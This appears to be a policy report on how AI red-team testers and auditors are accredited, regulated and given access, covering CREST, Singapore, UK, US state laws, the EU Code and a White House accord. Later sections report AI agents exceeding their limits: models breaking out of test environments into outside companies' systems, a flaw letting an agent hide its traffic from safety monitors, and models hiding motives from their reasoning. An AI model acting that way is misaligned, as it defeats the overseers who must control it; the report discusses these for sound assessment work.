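Under the rules on method, the company and the client agree before any attack which system to test, which threats matter and how much time a thorough test needs. If the client asks for a test that will not reveal how vulnerable the system is, the company must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the client insists, the company records its advice and the client's decision in the report. If a critical component is too risky to attack, the testers must look for another way to assess it, such as comparing its software version with lists of known flaws.

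During the test, the team tries each agreed threat against each major component. NCSC also sets minimum activities. For a web application, testers must list the points where outsiders can reach it, check for ten common kinds of weakness, exploit what they find, and repeat tests as users with different privileges. They can use automated scanners, but a company that relies heavily on them without interpreting the results fails the standard.

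The report must give the test dates, what was in and out of scope, any sampling, and any restrictions the client imposed. Testers must confirm each flaw where possible and rate its severity based on its technical seriousness, its likely effect on this client, and any defences already in place. If they lower a rating, they must explain why. They must also recommend a fix that doesn't favour any vendor's products.

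These reporting rules would help a buyer interpret a clean report on an AI system. If the testers found no serious flaws in a retailer's customer-service assistant, the retailer could at least see whether they had tried the refund tool or somebody had put it off limits. The rule on lowered ratings would also make it harder for a firm to quietly play down bad findings.

NCSC can also see finished work. Each company's contract must allow it to send NCSC a copy of the report, and the company's technical lead must act on NCSC's feedback. A reviewer can spot vague findings or poor explanations in the report. But the report will not include flaws that the testers missed, so NCSC can learn little from it about what share of flaws they find.

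Most of CHECK's rules on companies and reports would suit AI testing with few changes. The minimum activities are harder to adapt. A team can work through all of a web application's entry points and user roles, but even one category of attack on a chatbot, such as persuading the model to ignore its instructions, covers an unlimited number of possible prompts. An AI version of CHECK would also need testers to report how often each attack worked and who or what judged the outputs.

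### CREST's two AI accreditations

CREST launched two accreditations with similar names within a month. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST on 28 July, announced one for firms that use AI in their own penetration testing. It adds requirements on responsible AI use to CREST's general company standard, and an annex on AI-enabled testing to its penetration-testing standard. Poireault (2026) reported in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that ten firms held it by 3 September.

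The other accreditation, Security Testing of AI, is for firms that test their clients' AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) covered its launch on 25 August. A firm that uses AI only to scan ordinary websites could hold the July accreditation and know nothing about attacking chatbots, while a firm that attacks chatbots entirely by hand would not need that accreditation. The retailer should therefore ask a firm which accreditation it holds, since "CREST-accredited for AI" could mean either.

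For Security Testing of AI, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its testers, and its methods, governance, quality controls and tools. It also looks at how the firm identifies risks specific to AI and what evidence it uses to support its conclusions. The standard covers the whole system around a model:

- the application, its prompts and its system instructions
- data sources, the mechanisms that retrieve information from them, and memory
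- tools, plugins and connections to other software
- the layer that coordinates these parts, and any downstream systems that the AI's outputs affect

This breadth matters for the retailer, whose worst losses would probably come through the refund tool or the customer database. A tester who examined only the model might report that it had been tricked into approving a refund, and never learn that the payment system would have blocked the payment. Or the tester might find no fault in the model and miss a flaw in the way it retrieves orders.

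Applicants must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Firms that are not yet CREST members can also apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. The accreditation requirement gives buyers some assurance about ordinary security work. But the scheme focuses on security, so a buyer who mainly wants to know whether an assistant gives dangerous medical advice to teenagers would learn much less from it.

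Outsiders also can't easily tell how demanding the requirements are. CREST emails its standards to people who fill in a form, and its public list of available standards includes the July annex but not Security Testing of AI. Neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud gives a pass mark or mentions a practical test in which applicants attack a sample system. A firm's staff don't need CREST qualifications for the firm to be accredited. CREST judges them on their skills, experience and any qualifications they have. This allows for unusual backgrounds, but it also makes accreditation depend heavily on how strictly assessors judge the evidence.

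An existing CREST member with the penetration-testing accreditation pays £500 to apply for the AI supplement. At the prices in CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures*, a new member with revenue below £1 million would pay £1,500 to apply for the penetration-testing accreditation, £500 for the AI supplement, £1,500 to join and at least £7,500 for a year's membership. The first year would therefore cost at least £11,000 before tax, plus the staff time needed to prepare the evidence.

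### Singapore's programme

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the free AI Tester Accreditation Programme. When Singapore announced the programme in May 2026, the foundation said businesses struggled to identify capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to the country's economic development agency (EDB, 2026).

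The programme has since opened. On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) had already listed all five as interested in the scheme, along with a sixth firm, Asenion. We cannot tell how selective the programme is without knowing how many firms applied.

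The programme is for companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, and a company that sells only a testing product cannot apply. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the technical assessment checks the particular testing services that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The company assessment covers:

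- its track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore
- its financial sustainability
- its readiness and capacity to carry out the work
- whether its declared business matches what it can actually do

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes similar criteria. These company checks help a buyer who worries that a small supplier might go out of business halfway through a contract. They have little to do with finding flaws, so evidence of skill has to come mainly from the technical assessment.

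Accreditation lasts 12 months. Firms then apply for renewal, which lets the foundation check that they are still competent and apply any new requirements. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), Ng stressed that the foundation recognises firms for specific testing competencies and that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. Neither AsiaOne nor Chee lists the five firms' competencies, so a buyer would need to ask each firm.

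The foundation also says that an assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time. It leaves out later changes to the system, newly emerging risks, differences in how a system is deployed, and risks from connecting it to third-party systems. If the retailer's assistant issued refunds through an outside payment company, the risks from that connection could be left out, although CREST's standard covers downstream systems. The foundation adds that accrediting a tester does not certify the AI systems it tests, and that buyers remain responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

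### The UK's plan for a profession

Accreditation in the UK is still mostly at the planning stage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). That market includes audits of performance, bias and management as well as red teaming. None of the existing certifications for AI assurance had UKAS accreditation, according to *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

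The roadmap considers three ways to raise quality. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body, sets out the government's view of each:

| Option | What somebody would check | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's knowledge, or their skills and experience | Firms can show their staff's credentials, and staff get a clear career path | Training providers would have to enter the market, and a regulated professional body may be premature |
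| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit or performance test | Brings some consistency to the market quickly | Costly for small firms, and the standards may be too static |
| Accreditation by UKAS | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Gives firms a mark of credibility | Few technical standards exist to assess firms against |

The UK government chose to work towards a profession, and its summary of the roadmap commits it to convening a consortium to do this and developing a skills framework. The drawbacks in the table suggest that it chose this route because process certification and accreditation both depend on technical standards, which are scarce, whereas a consortium can write a code of ethics and describe the necessary skills without waiting for them. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, lists codes of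 conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices among the things besides exams that professionalising a field can involve.

According to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, the consortium's first-year tasks were to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework to prepare for professional certification. The government has since launched the consortium, and BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names the computer scientist Wendy Hall as a member and quotes UKAS on the plan to shape standards and competencies. It is unclear whether the consortium has completed either document. Its future may also be less certain now, because the roadmap came from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026.

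The UK plan is of little immediate help to buyers of red teaming. Even a finished skills framework would probably have to cover several occupations, from bias auditors to people who break into AI agents, and would need to treat attack skills separately.

### The argument over accrediting early

Firms already sell AI red teaming, and without accreditation, buyers will probably choose among them by familiar name or low price. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Tarre that clients of CREST's members wanted more information about the members' AI testing credentials, and that offering such tests was different from being able to deliver them. BSI has similarly warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. Both organisations sell the remedy they recommend, but buyers have made the same complaint. An accreditor can also require some things that are good practice whatever attacks turn out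 to work best, such as a clear scope and an honest account of restrictions.

Critics of early accreditation worry that it would lock in immature methods, and the field has agreed on few methods that a standard could include. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide excludes red-team testing, even when automated, and evaluations of AI agents. The network started with simpler automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, and it may cover the other areas later.

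An international standard will also take some time. Singapore proposed one on benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If an accreditor required firms to test today's best-known jailbreaks, they would have a reason to keep running those tests after developers had blocked the jailbreaks, and they would have less time to look for new ones.

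Supporters can reply that a standard can change. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, drew on certification in other industries, and the unit observed in another part of the series that such schemes mature continuously. NCSC reviews CHECK every year. In Singapore, IMDA released a guide to testing AI agents on the day it announced the first accredited firms, and the foundation could use yearly renewals to hold firms to it. Under the guide, testers should examine an agent's final output and also what it does throughout a task, which a standard written for chatbots might have missed.

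An accreditor can also leave the choice of attacks to the firm. In its earlier guidance, CREST mandated no method for penetration testing and looked instead for sound ways to scope a test, control the testers and protect client data. This largely answers the worry about freezing methods, but makes it harder to answer the objection that accreditors check paperwork more than skill. The less a standard requires of the testing itself, the more assessors have to rely on policies and templates. CREST asked for template contracts and letters of engagement rather than specific statements of work, so a firm with weak testers could do well on that evidence if its documents were well written.

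How much accreditation helps a buyer depends on how many weak firms pass. In the invented example of strong and weak testers, a buyer equally likely to hire either faced a 29% chance that a serious flaw remained after a clean report. If a review of documents passes 90% of the strong firms and 80% of the weak ones, hiring only accredited firms barely lowers that chance, to about 28%. If the accreditor passes 90% of the strong firms but only 20% of the weak ones, the chance falls to about 17%.

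Accreditors can check more than documents. UKAS watches some organisations at work, and its *Accreditation costs* includes one witnessed assessment in the cost of reassessing a small certification body. NCSC can read CHECK reports, and CREST has reserved the right to visit firms. These checks would expose a firm that doesn't follow its own procedures, but a team can follow its procedures and still miss a flaw that a better tester would find. A planted-flaw test would directly measure a team's ability to find flaws. It would also leave firms free to choose their methods, and the accreditor could change the flaws each year, so it answers the worries about both frozen methods and paperwork. The accreditor would have to build realistic systems and keep the answers secret, which would make accreditation more expensive. Showing whether accredited firms find more flaws in practice would still require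 data from real engagements.

Higher costs would strengthen the last objection, that accreditation shuts out small or unconventional testers. UKAS estimates the reassessment at £12,186 before tax, and warns that it may have to pay outside experts more than its £650 daily rate for niche technical work, which could well include AI red teaming. Eligibility rules are another barrier. Linguists who find failures in languages that security firms don't test would have to seek a penetration-testing accreditation to get CREST's AI one. Under CHECK, testers need security clearance and cannot do CHECK work for two companies, which would rule out many freelancers. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit was also concerned about shutting out start-ups, because they may bring in better techniques. It recommended a standard that protects quality without stifling competition.

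Each scheme partly addresses this. Singapore charges no fees, and its recognition of specific competencies should let a small firm qualify for the one kind of testing it does well. CREST halves some of its fees for small firms based in lower-income countries, and *The Accreditation Pathway* describes its staged route for younger companies. The entry stage costs £250 a year. The next stage costs £1,500 a year, and the firm assesses itself against CREST's standards, but CREST doesn't review the results. Buyers should therefore read the "Pathway+" logo as a sign that the firm hopes to become accredited. Unconventional testers may also be able to work through an accredited firm, since CREST's earlier guidance let members use contractors who follow the firm's procedures.

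A firm can also keep selling its services without accreditation, as long as buyers don't require it. Some buyers of penetration testing already require it, and CREST advertises access to such work as a benefit of membership. If buyers of AI testing start requiring it too, a capable small firm that cannot afford to apply will lose their business.

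## What laws and public commitments require of outside assessors

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but no state office will approve the auditors. California will approve assessors without requiring anyone to hire them, and Connecticut plans a small trial of approved assessors. Developers have voluntarily accepted outside assessment in the EU and under a White House accord. None of these measures would require the retailer with the customer-service assistant to hire a red team.

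Most of the US measures concern audits, not red teaming. These audits check whether a company has done what a law or its own published policy requires. The auditor may be able to do this by reading documents and interviewing staff, without attacking a model. US lawmakers also use "third party" for an assessor that the assessed company chooses and pays, though a stricter definition would make that assessor a second party.

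### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, notes that California and New York have similar laws for frontier developers but do not require such an audit.

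In a paper on independent verification organisations (IVOs), Kalkar and colleagues describe the Illinois rule as requiring audits for "catastrophic risk assessments". The enacted text is narrower. It requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, and to assess the developer's internal controls. The safety framework section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on new models and make no misleading statements about those risks. The auditor doesn't have to find out for itself whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

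The Act covers red teaming indirectly, by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check that its safeguards work. If a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will attack every new model for a month, the auditor should check that those attacks took place. But the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing, so a developer that commits to only a little can still comply.

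The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Its one example is having hired technical experts in frontier-model safety, as staff or contractors. A firm could argue that a past hire counts even if the expert has since left, and the Act doesn't expressly require an expert to work on the audit. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may fill part of this gap but were not written to measure skill at attacking AI models.

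The independence rules are more concrete. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't directly address whether a consultancy that helped write a developer's framework may later audit it. Auditing standards would probably limit this, since auditors generally avoid reviewing their own work.

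In practice, the developer decides who is competent. The state can object afterwards, because the attorney general receives a redacted copy of the audit report, which must list the personnel and describe the method. The Act sets no penalty for an incompetent auditor, but if the attorney general concluded that an audit didn't meet the Act's requirements, the state could sue the developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of that revenue.

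When lawmakers passed the bill, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the 2028 start gave the field roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise. Just over a year now remains.

### California's designation and register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on assessors on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designation and procedures for withdrawing it. The law sets no date for the first designation, although Kalkar and colleagues write that would-be IVOs must be designated by 2028.

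An applicant must show its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check its claims. The agency then has to consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant:

- assesses the risks of an AI system and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise"
- manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones
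- stays free of the assessed company's control when it reaches conclusions

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must consider false statements in an application, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's competence. The last of these would give the agency a basis for reviewing the designation of a red-teaming firm that repeatedly missed serious flaws other testers found easily, provided that somebody reported the misses.

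It is less clear whether a firm that only does red teaming can become an IVO. SB 813 classes an IVO as a type of "AI auditor", defined as someone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Yet it also allows an IVO to register without conducting compliance audits. The agency will have to decide which provision applies to a firm that only does red teaming.

Developers have little legal incentive to hire independent verification organisations (IVOs). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an early version would have protected developers whose models were certified. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of"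 such a case.

Lawmakers also dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed that change but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Its members could be among the companies that IVOs assess. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the agency's criteria are due.

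The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), limits the term to audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If the retailer hired a firm to trick its assistant into paying false refunds, the firm would probably not need to register unless the retailer wanted the test as evidence that it complies with a particular law.

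To register, an auditor must file its business details, the California laws it audits against, any relevant certifications, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also file its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. That basis could be the most useful item for buyers, because a firm that claims its methods are accurate would have to explain publicly how it knows. However, firms may redact trade secrets, and a firm that makes no such claims does not have to provide this explanation.

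Registration doesn't involve an exam, and the agency must state that it does not endorse the auditors it lists. The law does require the people assigned to an audit to have, between them, the "knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit". This improves on the Illinois clause because it applies to the people who do the work, but it is circular because it defines a competent team as one with the skills needed for competent work.

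AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the US laws. An auditor cannot audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run. It cannot assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job there during the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final law has no waiting period.

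A licensed California accountant or accounting firm counts as meeting the competence and independence rules if it follows its own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against it. Those standards require professional competence, but the board would have to decide what competence means when an accountant signs off on the safeguards around an AI agent, and it probably has little experience with that question. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct by other auditors, remove them from the register after giving them a chance to respond, and refer cases to the attorney general.

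### Connecticut's pilot and the plans in Congress

Connecticut's pilot first appeared in SB 5, an online safety law. An omnibus law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), replaced that version with substantially similar provisions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations, and a policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot. The replacement probably starts on 1 July 2027, the start date BABL AI gives for the earlier version.

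Participation is voluntary for developers, but Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, reports that companies whose systems pass will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. This comes closer than California's final law to the legal benefit that the state's lawmakers dropped. It also makes the department's choice of assessors more important, since a developer that wants protection in court has a reason to prefer the most lenient of the five.

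The skills an assessor needs depend on what it has to verify. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) described the earlier bill's programme as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom describes the enacted version as verifying models against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. A lawyer with some technical help could do much of the compliance work, but verifying models against those standards may well require people who can attack a model. With only five places to fill, the department could examine each applicant's practical skills closely.

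Other states have done less. Kalkar and colleagues list a Virginia law of April 2026 under which a state commission will study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill for a voluntary IVO licence. They also describe two proposals in Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license most IVOs to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

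The FRONTIER AI Act would require developers to undergo assessment, as Illinois does, and have the government check the assessors, as California does. But MLex (2026) reported that federal legislation was stalled in September, and it expected other states to follow California in the coming year. If Congress does pass a law, developers can satisfy the Illinois law by complying with the federal one, as long as Illinois has designated it and its audits are at least roughly as strict.

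### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and to carry out adversarial testing. It doesn't require outsiders to do this work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act. Meta announced that it would not sign, and developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

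Signatories of the Code agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outsiders if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a suitable reference model that the developer already understands well. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. A developer that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

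To qualify under the Code, evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. For evaluation teams generally, the Code lists a relevant doctorate and three years' work in a relevant field among the signs of expertise. These are easy to check, but they don't show how many of a model's flaws someone would find.

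The second exception is reasonable when qualified testers are scarce, but the developer runs the search and judges the applicants. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing could set requirements that nobody meets. The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance and can question such a decision, but it can enforce the underlying legal duties, with fines, only from August 2026, a year after they began.

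### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest US commitment and also the vaguest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

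The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

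The text creates no legal duty, but it leaves open making the measures law later. Trump told reporters that the text was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each should also have formed its internal safety team and announced a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

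The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they could use to judge the controls. This could be useful if they help spot weak standards early. It could also compromise the auditors, since one who helps write a standard may later have to criticize it. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and receive the findings years later without breaking its promise.

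As of 6 December, it was unclear whether any of the six had named an auditor for the accord, but some already had outside assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to embedding independent evaluators in their companies, and that Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

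A company might count such arrangements towards the accord, which accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but the two may do different jobs. An evaluator might spend a month measuring whether a model can write malware and never check whether the company's monitoring would detect it doing so. The December list mentions only an auditor, which may be shorthand or may reflect a preference for firms that review controls rather than firms that attack models.

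Avani Desai made the main objection to the accord in November, arguing in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and methods, and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would probably gain from stricter qualifications. Her objection is still sound because the external layer, as Mascellino describes it, specifies the assessor's task and requires independence but sets no test of competence or independence.

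### Who has to judge the assessors

The table sets the measures side by side. SB 813, AB 1405 and the Connecticut pilot leave companies free to go without an assessment.

| | Who must undergo assessment | Who may assess | How assessors show competence | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A firm with no financial interest in the developer | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring safety experts | The developer, though the state can sue later | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
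| California SB 813 | Nobody | For IVO status, auditors that the state designates | An application with qualifications and methods | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, for audits of compliance with state law | A public filing, plus a duty to assign a capable team | The auditor, though the agency can remove it | Registration required from 1 January 2029 |
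| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Up to five approved organisations | Approval by the state | Department of Consumer Protection | Probably from 1 July 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risks, with two exceptions | Independent external evaluators | Expertise in the risk and experience in evaluation | The developer, under the AI Office's oversight | Underlying duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
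| White House accord | The six signatories | An independent external auditor or evaluator | No stated test | Each company | Hiring by 31 December 2026 |

Companies that must undergo assessment make the first judgement about whether their assessor is good enough, and nobody has to use the assessors that a state approves. A developer could close this gap voluntarily by choosing a California IVO for its Illinois audit. This would be difficult at first because California's criteria may not appear until the day the Illinois duty begins.

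Illinois's attorney general might also treat designation by California as good evidence of competence, even though the Illinois law doesn't mention it. But the two roles only partly overlap. An organisation might deserve designation for its skill at measuring cyber risks but know little about auditing a large company's internal controls.

### Turning "competent" into something a regulator can check

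Suppose a six-person red-team firm applies to become a California IVO. It sends CVs, a list of past clients and a description of its methods. The agency must decide whether the applicants have "sufficient technical expertise", but the law doesn't specify what work they must be qualified to do. Like Singapore's scheme, the agency should start by naming the work that a designation covers. This could include attacking AI agents that can spend money, or testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

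The agency would then need a way to measure skill. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. However, the agency could test a red team's ability to find many kinds of flaws by planting them in a test system. Its task would also be easier than ranking two good firms, as a buyer might want to do, because it only has to keep out weak ones.

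With a pass mark of 14 out of 20 planted flaws, a firm that finds 90% of flaws on average would pass more than 99% of the time. One that finds 50% would pass about 6% of the time, and one that finds 30% would almost never pass. The test would be least reliable near the pass mark, where a firm with a true rate of 70% would fail about four times in ten. These figures assume that all the flaws are equally hard to find and that each find is independent of the others. The agency could let firms near the pass mark retry on a different system, though repeated attempts would also give weak firms more chances to pass by luck.

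Because skilled testers can change jobs, a firm's designation should depend on who took the test, and the firm should have to tell the agency when those testers leave. SB 813 already requires IVOs to report changes to their application information, but only once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. A firm that lost its two best testers in its first month could keep its status for most of a year before the agency found out. The agency could ask for faster notice in its own requirements.

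Regulators also need staff who can set these tests and interpret the results. California's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers probably know better than anyone what a capable tester looks like, but their employers would benefit from undemanding assessors. The agency will therefore need enough expertise of its own to weigh their advice. The agency will also need money. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let the state charge applicants to cover its costs, but the final text does not. The fees under AB 1405 pay for the register of auditors, so they may not be available for practical tests of IVOs.

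The agency must consider standards from other governments and independent experts. It could save some of this work by accepting a CREST or Singapore accreditation as partial evidence, but it should first check what each scheme tests, since neither was designed for deciding who may assess frontier models.

An Illinois auditor needs a different test because its main task is to check compliance. The attorney general could give candidates a fictional developer's framework, test records and emails, and see how many of the developer's few broken promises they notice. For example, the developer might have promised "expert outside testing" of every model, while the records show that its red teaming consisted of two days of stock prompts run by a firm with no relevant experience. An auditor who cannot recognise that failure would approve the paperwork and miss its most important problem.

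## What access and time testers are given

A strong tester can miss a flaw because their access doesn't extend to it or because the engagement ends before they find it. Suppose the strong tester in the earlier example, who finds 90% of the flaws within reach, can reach only a third of the system's flaws. They will find 30% of the total, the same rate as the weak tester, so a clean report from either is equally weak evidence that the system has no flaws.

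The evaluation organisation METR found a flaw of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic runs monitors, which are AI systems that read the activity of its internal AI agents and flag harmful behaviour. An agent could change one setting to make its traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, and the monitors would probably never read it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No tester, however skilled, could have found it through Anthropic's public chatbot, because customers don't use the software that contained it.

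### What each level of access can show

| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Can a customer trick a shop's assistant into a false refund? | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it |
| Version with safeguards removed | Could the model help write malware if its safeguards failed? | How well the safeguards work |
| Internal reasoning and logs | Did the model suspect a test? Did anyone notice an earlier failure? | Whatever the logs failed to record |
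| Model weights and versions saved during training | Does further training undo the safeguards? When did a bad habit appear? | How staff use and supervise the model |
| Staff and documents | Who reads an alert, and how quickly? What worries the engineers? | Whether written procedures work in practice |

Most outside evaluations of frontier models have used an API, which lets software send prompts to a model. Testers can get more access through an API than the public product offers. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model writes while working through a problem. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published about the evaluation.

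Access to an agent's raw reasoning can make its behaviour much easier to detect. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which monitors caught an average of 52% of the behaviour they were looking for without this access, and 80% with it. The monitors were automated, so human testers might gain more or less from it.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, can reveal problems that don't show in the finished model. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also learn to stop writing down a motive it still has. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might then find nothing suspicious in its reasoning, while one with the checkpoints could see the motive appear and later disappear from the reasoning. Apollo Research argues that tests of final versions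 could not have caught an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during internal testing, well before any final version existed.

Testers who have a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can also study its internal activity and retrain it. This access is the hardest to get because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls.

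Testers can learn different things from documents and from staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe how developers intend a system to work, which may differ from how it actually works. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A reviewer could have checked the arithmetic behind the 0.1% figure and confirmed it without learning that the monitors had not run on those tests.

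The retailer with the customer-service assistant can easily give its testers some of this access, because it owns the refund rules, the order database and the assistant's logs, and its engineers can explain how they connect. It probably licenses the model, in which case it cannot share the weights and often cannot share the raw reasoning. Its testers can do without these if they are mainly checking whether customers can steal money.

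### How much time testers get

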